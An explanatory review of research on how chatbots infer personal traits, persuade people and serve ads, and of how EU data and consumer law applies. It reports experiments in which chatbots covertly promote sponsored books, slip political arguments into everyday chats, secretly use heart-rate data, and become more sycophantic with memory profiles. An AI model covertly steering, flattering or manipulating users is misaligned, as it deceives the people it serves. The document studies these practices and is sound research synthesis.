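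The chatbots that asked most openly for personal data collected the most, but people trusted them less and often lied to them. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants gave false details, 33 of them to these chatbots. A friendlier version collected less data than these chatbots but more than an ordinary one. People trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and were no more likely to report giving it false information. Apparently, they wanted to be truthful to a pleasant listener more than they wanted to be cautious.

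People mostly gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. In the experiment with free-form conversations, steering the chat towards personality did not make people enjoy it less.

### What redaction protects

Companies and researchers often remove names, places and numbers from text before they store or share it. Staab and colleagues tested this with a commercial Microsoft tool that blanked out locations, people, organisations, dates, ages and amounts of money. GPT-4 still identified the writer's location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86% with the original text.

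The protection was strongest where people had stated the fact outright. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the attributes that human readers had found easiest, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, which had to be pieced together from scattered hints. Removing a name or an account number is worth doing because a thief can use those directly, but it leaves the hints in place. To hide the probable gender of the person in the invented example, a tool would have to remove both the ward and the cake, which would leave nothing of the request.

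Redaction does not reliably hide identity either. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and the pseudonymous profiles or conversations of Hacker News forum users and people Anthropic had interviewed. The agent identified many of them with few false matches, a task that would take a human investigator hours. People who write little are safer because they reveal fewer details to match.

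People whom a model misreads can still be harmed, because a company can act on a wrong guess as easily as on a right one. An advertiser that wanted to reach women could profit from Zaman and Garimella's predictions. Of the people the model labelled as women, 76% were women, compared with 34% of the whole sample, so less of the budget would be spent on men than without targeting. But the ad would never reach half of the women, many of whom had asked about software or finance. If the ad were for a job or a loan, these women would lose an opportunity without knowing that anyone had guessed their gender, and because they never stated it, they would have no wrong entry to correct.

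## How persuasive is a chatbot that starts with no data on the person?

To measure how much more convincing a chatbot's messages become when it guesses things about a person, researchers need to know how well it persuades when nobody has given it a profile.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. They marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored without telling participants, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. The others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Whenever a chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches to the request, one of them sponsored.

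| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

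People who noticed no bias got a detection score of zero. Everyone else's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot that described every book neutrally changed little. Telling the chatbot to promote the sponsored books raised their share of choices by 34.4 percentage points. If the promotion steered nobody away from the sponsored books, it changed the choice of nearly half of the 73.2% of people who would otherwise have picked another book. The two chatbots had the same information about customers but different instructions. All five models were about equally persuasive.

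The chatbots did much of their selling by neglecting the unsponsored books. They attached caveats to these books or described them flatly, and they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbots did this more. Personalising the pitch for the sponsored book was also linked to more sponsored choices, but less strongly. These are only associations, because the models picked their own tactics and may have used more of them on receptive customers.

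The chatbots did have one useful piece of information about each person, their request. Every sponsored book was among the five closest matches, so the chatbots were steering people between books they might plausibly enjoy. Pushing a poor match would have been harder. But Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, and they think an advertiser who matched books to readers could do even better.

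At the end, each person could swap the book for $1. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept it, and the differences weren't significant. People steered by a chatbot therefore valued their books about as much as everyone else did. The chatbots didn't make people want a book more, so the sponsors gained at the expense of other publishers.

### Labels and hidden intent

The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and the "Sponsored" labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that labels don't work because, judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The labelled group also took part two weeks after the unlabelled group, in a separate experiment.

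Disclosure did weaken persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), where a chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The difference may be due to what people learn from the disclosure. A label on a book marks that book as an advertisement, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's lukewarm remarks about the other four are part of the same sales pitch. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't apply them to the chatbot's advice.

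Chatbots that hid their sales intent lost about 60% of the sales gain that open promotion had produced over neutral descriptions. They wrote less about the sponsored books and were less dismissive of the others. Even so, they sold nearly twice as many sponsored books as the search page did, and only 15% of their customers reported any bias.

### Political arguments from seven models

Chatbots without a profile of the person can also change political opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In August 2025, chatbots argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour. Everyone who discussed an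 issue heard the same side.

The chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, they moved 13.6% of people, against an estimated 5.9% for an advertisement. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers adapted the 5.9% figure from an earlier experiment.

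The chatbots also had more time. They typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, about four times as many as a person speaks in a minute. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more than a short advertisement, which is useful to a campaign choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that the chatbots' arguments were better.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. Each chatbot argued against the view the person had just stated, so its message did depend on one fact about the person.

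Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence did not make them more persuasive overall. It raised Claude's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In the much larger British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used older models, the same instruction was the most effective of eight. The best way to make a chatbot persuasive apparently depends on the model, and a persuader can find it by testing prompts, without collecting anyone's data.

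Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Opinions changed more when the chatbot asked about the person's situation and responded to points they had made, but calls to action, such as "Call your state representative", were most strongly linked to opinion change. The chatbot may use these tactics more with people who are already being persuaded, so the ratings don't establish that the tactics work.

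These effects fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including professional canvassers, and found that the chatbots raised more real money for charity. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 14% of the chatbots' effect on opinions remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation appeals, neither the chatbots nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

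### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation on a set subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied a chatbot that had to fit its arguments into conversations people started for their own reasons.

They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

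- In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this only where the subject came up naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.
- In the control group (1,106), the assistant had no such instruction.
- In the overt group (632), the assistant also had no such instruction, but a chatbot in the final survey openly argued against the person's view.

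Covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single overt conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted 1% of people, which could be chance, and the overt conversation shifted 21%.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. Only a third of the covert group had encountered an argument after five weeks. Velez and colleagues then showed every user an economic news story and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Even then, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

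The instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, which implies an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people it reached. If the covert arguments had worked as well as the overt conversation, which had an effect of 0.36, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations. The shortage of openings to make an argument therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the covert arguments reduced it by a further factor of five.

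The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Most people had also heard them days or weeks before the final survey, while the overt group answered immediately after its conversation. Among people who had an opening for an argument in the last 24 hours, the effect on those reached was 0.14, about two fifths of the overt effect. That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose it after seeing the results and people's own behaviour determined who was in the group. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as the third with the fewest openings, but changed their minds no more.

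Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the company. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it.

The covert assistant knew which side each person was on, and Velez and colleagues had asked people who already used a chatbot to bring a document summarising their preferences and past conversations. They didn't test an assistant without this document, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. But even with a profile and four weeks of familiarity, the assistant persuaded far less than an unfamiliar persuader that had the person's full attention.

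### Why shopping differs from politics

The 61.2% and the 0.034 are less contradictory than they look. Everyone in the e-book experiment had come to choose a book, so the chatbot had a chance to persuade in every conversation, and the person decided on the spot. Chatbots get few such chances in politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

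According to figures that Salvi and colleagues cite, 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. A chatbot that earns money from recommendations therefore has many chances to persuade, and it doesn't need to work out who would be interested, because customers tell it what they are looking for.

In the field experiment, the researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and didn't train the models to be more persuasive. They picked an issue on which few people have firm opinions, paid people to chat every week and told them at the start that they might see persuasive information. Some of these choices make covert persuasion look weaker than a determined company could make it, and others make it look stronger.

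### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Since chatbots can persuade without a profile, the value of memory or inference is how much more persuasive it makes them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot with no memory, one that received summaries of the earlier sessions, or one that received a profile based on a long survey about the person's background, personality and life.

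People rated the chatbots with memory or a profile as much more personalised, but they didn't feel closer to those chatbots or report more intimate conversations with them. Closeness grew day by day in all three groups, as did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, so familiarity with the chatbot mattered more than the data it had on the person.

On the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised chatbot than from the ordinary one, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive, but this can't fully explain the result because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet. It differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions to personalise, and those alone seem to have put people off. The group with survey profiles caught up over the following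 days.

Memory may have encouraged people to reveal more. They made an average of 3.3 personal disclosures to the chatbot with memory and 3.0 to the ordinary one. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but disclosures also rose faster from day to day with the chatbot that had memory. If the effect is real, a chatbot with memory gathers more data to remember without its users feeling that they are being more open.

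None of this measures persuasion, because the chatbots had no position or product to promote. The closest test was a final task in which a chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. People who had talked to the chatbot with memory accepted no more impossible suggestions than other participants did. They accepted a slightly higher number of plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

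### Explanations tailored to a person's job

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured persuasion in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 British participants about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and showed them an expert panel's case for setting aside money to cover the project's risks. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered both questions again.

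Every assistant used the same arguments. Some explained them through the person's job, studies or hobbies, after saying "Let me explain it based on your background in" the relevant field. Some were warm, with praise and emojis. Some did both, and some did neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive, though the one that combined tailoring and warmth did about as well. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about seven points. Tailoring may have made the assistant less persuasive because analogies to someone's job take up space without adding evidence about floods. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for length and readability.

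The decision hardly depended on the assistant's style. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards, whichever assistant they talked to. Trust in the assistant didn't change detectably either. Every participant talked to an assistant, so Yazan and colleagues could not measure how many people would have changed their minds without one.

The experiment tested announced tailoring on a topic where a person's job was irrelevant. A chatbot that chose different arguments for different people without saying so might be more persuasive.

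### The price of a wrong guess

Inferred traits are sometimes wrong, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) suggests that tailoring a message to the wrong traits can be worse than not tailoring it. In two studies, it compared charity appeals tailored to the reader, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader, and general appeals. Correctly tailored appeals raised more donations than general ones in one study but not the other. Wrongly tailored appeals did worse than general ones in both.

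Suppose that a correct guess raises the average donation by $g$ and a wrong one lowers it by $l$. If the guess is correct with probability $p$, tailoring pays only when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a wrong guess lowers donations by twice as much as a correct guess raises them, the chatbot must guess right more than two thirds of the time for tailoring to raise donations overall. In Zaman and Garimella's test on ChatGPT histories, 76% of the people the model labelled as women were women, so tailoring to those labels would raise donations. The model was wrong about age far more often, so tailoring to its age guesses would probably lower them. A careful persuader would tailor only when the model was confident and otherwise send the general appeal.

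### A chatbot that reads heart rate

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gains from extra data, but it was also the smallest experiment. Its 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets with built-in sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen. In two of these conversations, the model received the sensor readings after every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state, adjust its tone and not mention the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

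While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had sensor data (3.75 against 2.33). Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data. People moved towards its position in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% of those without it.

These effects are large, but there are reasons to doubt them. With 24 people, the interval around the 0.57 runs from 0.06 to 1.07. The model also received its instructions and the data together. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of responses when the model had both, 15% when it had only the instructions and 3% when it had only the data, so the combination changed what the model wrote. But the persuasion experiment had no group with instructions and no data, or with somebody else's heart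 rate, so it can't show how much of the effect came from having the person's own data.

Some of the gain could come from a change of style. About 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it had sensor data, compared with 92% when it didn't. A chatbot that makes statements may be more convincing than one that keeps asking rhetorical questions, and any company could tell its chatbot to ask fewer of them, even without sensor data.

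After the researchers revealed the sensing, the gap in perceived persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. People's opinions still moved about as much as before. The researchers always revealed the sensing halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings.

### Memory and agreement

Memory also changes how a chatbot treats people when nobody has told it to persuade them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending it 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, which had judged the person asking to be in the wrong each time.

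When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no information about the user, 30% of its answers did not suggest any fault. With a memory profile distilled from a student's chats, that share rose by 45 percentage points. It rose by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, and did not change significantly for GPT-5.1.

The full transcripts had much less effect than the profiles on the first three models, adding 12, 2 and 4 points. A profile contains less information than the transcript it summarises, so information alone can't explain the difference. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction had more influence than the data. Even unrelated conversations with no details about the student raised agreement by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

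Their political test comes closest to measuring the effect of inferring a person's views. Two of the models explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how well each explanation matched their own views and how accurately the model described their politics. Chat history alone made no significant difference, but when the model had inferred a student's politics correctly, its explanations matched the student's views better by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

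An accurate guess therefore did change what the model wrote, but the researchers didn't measure whether any of the students' opinions changed. An explanation that mirrors someone's politics may please them without changing their views. It could also earn trust that the persuader uses later, but the experiments didn't test this.

### What no experiment has isolated

The studies of memory and adaptation measured quite different things:

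| Study | What the chatbot knew | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Earlier sessions or a survey profile | Closeness, reliance, disclosure and willingness to take advice, but not persuasion |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job, studies and hobbies, as stated by the person | Persuasion, reliance and trust |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* | True or false details about the reader | Persuasion (donations) |
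| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Persuasion and perceived persuasiveness |
| Jain and colleagues | Two weeks of real chats | The model's answers, but not their effect on people |

None of these studies isolates the effect of traits that a chatbot infers from the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues tested only stated attributes and call inferred ones an important gap.

The gap is hard to close because a language model has no separate inference step to switch off. It processes everything the person has typed whenever it replies. In an example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion in dialogue, someone complains that a protest "blocks traffic and bothers my friends". The model infers that this person cares more about practical considerations than principles, and changes its argument to suit. Any chatbot that answers the complaint sensibly will adapt its argument in a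 similar way, even if it infers nothing about the person's character.

Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a rough range for how much more persuasive a chatbot could become in one political conversation by inferring the person's traits. Conversations moved people 2.9 to 3.6 points further than a written message by the same model. Inferred traits probably account for only part of that gain, because the chatbot also offered extra facts and replied to objections. Giving the chatbot the person's real views and traits in advance added 0.43 points. Inferred traits are a less accurate version of the same information, so they shouldn't add more than that unless the conversation reveals something a survey would miss.

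The range is less informative about a chatbot that talks to the same person for months. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory for insurance sales that records how persuadable each customer profile is, which kinds of argument have worked on it and its negotiating style. None of the experiments above gave a chatbot such a record, which could be more useful to a seller than the customer's age or politics.

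A direct test would compare three versions of the same chatbot, all with the same instructions to personalise. One would receive a profile inferred from the person's own messages, another a profile inferred from a stranger's messages, and the third an empty profile. The difference in persuasiveness between the versions with the person's own profile and the empty one would measure the value of the inference, and the version with the stranger's profile would show how much a wrong profile reduces persuasiveness. If inferred traits help as little as stated ones did, detecting the gain would take tens of thousands of participants.

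## Do data limits reach what a chatbot learns?

Suppose that Ana, the shopper with the running shoes, asks a chatbot for advice before she visits any shop. She types that she runs 20 kilometres a week, has wide feet, can spend €100 and needs the shoes before a race in May. Neither ATT nor blocking third-party cookies restricts this message. Apple's rule concerns data that a company links with data from other companies, but Ana gave these details to the chatbot's owner on its own service, so they are first-party data. A seller can learn more from them than from a visit to a shoe page.

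Limits on offsite data may make messages to chatbots more valuable. After ATT, the advertisers that had depended most on Meta moved some of their spending to Google, which could still use what people typed into its search engine. People often give chatbots longer and more detailed requests than they give search engines.

### What Meta and OpenAI do with conversations

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps. More than a billion people use Meta AI every month. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Fortune (2025) reported that users could not opt out, and that the change would not apply at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it hoped to extend the change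 everywhere soon.

Meta promises not to use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. The promise covers only ads, while the new policy also covers recommended posts and videos. It also excludes conversations about these subjects, but not conclusions about them drawn from other conversations. Lee and colleagues found that words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", which are not political subjects, indicated a writer's party.

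Naidu (2025) reports in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Meta may also use information from its other products to personalise its AI features, so Meta AI could know which accounts Ana follows before she types anything. Facebook's policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). If a friend asks Meta AI for present ideas for Ana and mentions that she has just taken up running, Meta can collect that fact without Ana doing anything.

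OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads are labelled, appear below an answer and do not influence it. The system picks them using the current conversation and the person's general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memory and the person's reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, but no chats.

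In August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* announced ads in 31 more countries. Personalised ads were not available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI will ask people to opt in before it uses more than the current topic and a few basic signals. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* reports that Europeans who refuse will still see ads matched to their live conversation and approximate location.

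An advertiser therefore probably loses much less when someone refuses personalisation in a chatbot than on a news site, though the experiments that withheld data all ran before chatbot ads existed. Goldfarb and Tucker found that ads on general sites lost all of their measured effect when European law restricted tracking, because a news page reveals little about its reader. Ana's conversation with a chatbot includes her budget, her shoe width and her deadline. OpenAI tells marketers that people can explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face".

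OpenAI has also added offsite data. By August 2026, advertisers could use its pixel and Conversions API to report purchases, and "custom audiences" to reach chosen groups of customers. PPC Land reports that under OpenAI's April 2026 US privacy policy, the company receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners for targeting elsewhere. Rules on offsite tracking can restrict these parts of the system. They would make it harder to learn whether Ana bought the shoes, but would not make it harder to learn what she wanted.

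### How European law treats a guess

Under the GDPR, a company's guess about an identifiable person is personal data even if it is wrong. If a company stores "probably a nurse" on someone's account, that person can ask to see the label, have it corrected and object to its use for direct marketing. If they object, the company must stop using it for that purpose.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, politics, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A company needs a person's explicit consent to use such data for advertising. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a spouse's name could count as sensitive because it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. On a strict reading, much ordinary chat is also sensitive because it can reveal this kind of information.

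Other parts of the GDPR limit what a company does with data it already holds. The company must collect data for stated purposes, not reuse it in ways incompatible with them, use no more than they require, and keep it no longer than necessary. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the court decided that a platform must limit which types of personal data it uses for advertising and for how long. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Meta still has not solved this problem.

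The GDPR doesn't set a number of days for keeping personal data, and it doesn't list which inferences a company may draw. A company that describes its purpose as "helping you with what you need over time" can use that purpose to justify keeping years of chats, unless a regulator or court rejects the justification.

### Six kinds of limit

Data rules differ in which of the four uses of data they interrupt: targeting, tailoring, controlling how often someone sees an ad, or measurement. The table applies six kinds of limit to a company that runs a chatbot and also sells ads.

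| Limit on | Example of a rule | Uses it blocks | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | No data from other companies' sites | Retargeting; measuring purchases made elsewhere | Use everything people type |
| Combination | No joining of chats with Instagram activity | Targeting and tailoring across services; matching ads to purchases elsewhere | Target, tailor and cap ads within one service |
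| Retention | Delete each chat when it ends | Targeting and tailoring from history; caps across sessions; measuring later purchases | Use the current conversation |
| Inference | No guessing of traits people have not stated | Targeting by inferred trait; tailoring to a stored guess | Use stated facts, cap ads and measure sales |
| Use for advertising | No chat data in choosing ads | Targeting of ads; caps and measurement if the rule names them | Tailor answers and recommend posts |
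| Persuasive conduct | No hidden promotion | None directly | Use data in all four ways, within the limits on what the chatbot may do |

Limits on data collection are hard to apply to the conversation itself, because a chatbot has to read a request to answer it. Software can strip out names and numbers first, but Staab and colleagues found that this leaves most of the scattered hints about the user in place. People can also choose to share less. ChatGPT's Temporary Chats show no ads and don't use or update memory, but they protect only people who think to open one.

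### Combining chats with everything else

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) directly restricts combining personal data. It applies to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Meta. Without the user's consent, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from third parties. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper must offer a less personalised but equivalent service.

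Meta first responded, in November 2023, by offering users a choice between personalised ads and a paid subscription without ads. The Commission fined it €200 million in April 2025. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains that users could not freely consent to having their data combined. The decision covered March to November 2024, after which Meta added a third option of less personalised ads. The Current, a trade publication, says these ads rely on contextual signals. Meta (2026) is appealing against the fine and says the third option goes far beyond what the law requires.

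In January 2026, Meta introduced new screens where EU users who choose ads over the subscription, which costs from €5.99 a month, must choose between personalised and less personalised ads. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) presents this as the first such choice on Meta's social networks.

BEUC objects that the important choice comes late in the sequence, that people who pick less personalised ads get "ad breaks" that interrupt their browsing, and that Meta probably preselects the personalised option for many users. These details could matter a great deal. Farronato and colleagues found that most rejections disappear when the reject button is on a second screen. BEUC's point about ad breaks is also strong, since a company that lacks data doesn't have to interrupt people. In March 2026 BEUC asked the Commission to impose periodic penalty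 payments on Meta where appropriate.

The effect of a combination rule on a chatbot depends on whether the chatbot counts as a separate service. Suppose Meta extends its chat-based ads to Europe and Ana talks to Meta AI inside Instagram. If Meta AI is a separate service, Meta needs her consent to use the chat for Instagram ads. If it is a feature of Instagram, Meta can argue that it is not combining data across services. Meta's 2026 compliance report names only Facebook Gaming Play and Facebook Dating as "other services" that need a separate choice from the user. Where the chat policy applies, Meta draws the boundary by account, so it does not use a person's WhatsApp chats with Meta AI to personalise their other accounts unless they have linked WhatsApp to them.

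The European Commission and the EU's board of data protection regulators, the EDPB (2025), published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the draft does not let a gatekeeper combine data on the basis of its "legitimate interest", so it has to ask users for consent. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of that year.

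### Forgetting

The evidence that data limits would restrict what a chatbot learns is strongest for limits on retention, because inferences improve with more text. In an earlier invented example, ten clues that each multiply the odds by 1.5 raise a chatbot's confidence from 50% to 98%. If each conversation contains two such clues and the company deletes everything afterwards, the odds never go above 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a confidence of 69%. In real tests, models also inferred gender much better from long chat histories than from single conversations.

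The effect of limiting how long a company may keep chats depends on the time allowed and the trait being inferred. Zaman and Garimella's model needed far fewer messages to infer gender or country than to infer age. With a three-month limit, a company would still learn the gender and country of most regular users.

A retention rule has to cover the original chats as well as the system's summary of them. OpenAI lets people delete what ChatGPT remembers and turn memory off, but neither step deletes their past chats. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again makes it refer to the information less but does not delete the source. Clearing the data used for ads removes a person's ad history and topics but not the conversations. If the person leaves personalisation and past chats switched on, the system can presumably work out the topics again. OpenAI stops using deleted ads data immediately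 but may keep it on its servers for up to 30 days.

Forgetting would prevent the kind of record that *MERIT* proposed for insurance sales, which notes the arguments that have worked on a customer. It would also break some harmless uses. A frequency cap needs to recognise someone for days, and an advertiser that counts purchases within seven days of a click needs a week of data. A rule could let a company briefly keep records for these uses while requiring it to delete the conversation.

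Deletion does little about persuasion within one sitting, for which a chatbot needs no stored data.

### Banning the guess

A ban on inferring traits would work best against stored labels, such as an audience of "women aged 25 to 34" that a company derived from chats and sells to advertisers, because a regulator can look for them in a database. A language model can also infer traits while writing a reply, without recording them. A regulator can't easily find these inferences, and the company can't switch them off separately. The rights to see and correct data are also weak here, because the company has no entry to show or correct.

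A ban on inferring personal traits could also remove protections. To keep ads away from people under 18, OpenAI predicts users' ages from signals such as when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. If it could use only the age people state, a 14-year-old could get ads by entering an earlier birth year. But age was the trait that Zaman and Garimella's model predicted worst, so any such estimate will misclassify some adults and children. A workable rule would probably have to limit how companies use inferences rather than ban them.

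### Keeping chats out of advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits how online platforms use personal data for advertising. It bans ads based on profiling with the GDPR's sensitive categories of data, even with the user's consent. It also bans showing ads based on profiling to people the platform knows, with reasonable certainty, to be minors. The rules have applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024.

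It is uncertain whether the ban covers ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. The ban applies to online platforms, which the DSA defines separately from search engines. The designation brings other duties, including risk assessments and outside audits, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The GDPR's consent rule still applies, and OpenAI's policy keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics.

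Conversations also blur the distinction the ban relies on. If someone tells a chatbot about their diabetes and sees an ad for glucose monitors, the company could call the ad contextual because it matched the topic on the screen. That would be reasonable on a health website, where many people are reading on behalf of a relative or out of curiosity, but in a chat the topic may be the person's own diagnosis.

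Political ads face stricter rules. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has allowed online publishers to target political ads with personal data only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Publishers may not use sensitive data to profile people at all. Google and Meta instead stopped selling political ads in the EU, citing legal uncertainty and operational difficulties. OpenAI currently allows no political ads in ChatGPT.

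The regulation was written with bought data and tracking in mind, and its requirement that data come from the person concerned is a serious obstacle to both. The requirement hardly limits a campaign's own chatbot, because voters describe their worries to it directly. The campaign would still need explicit consent, and it could not profile people by their political opinions, which are sensitive data. But the rules on targeting mostly concern who receives an ad. A chatbot open to anyone does not need to select its audience, and it adapts its arguments after the person arrives.

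Limits on using personal data for advertising don't cover a chatbot's answers. A company could keep every chat out of its ad system and still let the assistant's memory of past chats shape how it talks about shoes, insurance or a minimum wage.

### Rules on what the chatbot may do

The largest effect of any chatbot on a purchase came from changing its instructions. In the e-book experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, telling the chatbots to promote sponsored books more than doubled the share of people who chose one, without any extra data on customers. A rule against undisclosed promotion would have prevented that, but none of the limits on data would have.

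EU consumer law already contains such rules. A company that answers an online search with paid results must clearly disclose the payment. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which excludes cases such as buying the wrong novel. A second ban in the AI Act covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It does not mention temporary states such as tiredness, which *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* gives as an example of when a company might choose to show someone an ad.

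OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers is a conduct rule that the company set for itself. An auditor could test it with a version of the e-book experiment. The auditor would choose at random which products count as paid for, put the same requests to the chatbot many times, and check whether it recommends or praises the paid ones more. The auditor would not need personal data or knowledge of the model's inner workings, but would need the company's cooperation. Outsiders can see which products an answer favors, but not whether the makers paid for it.

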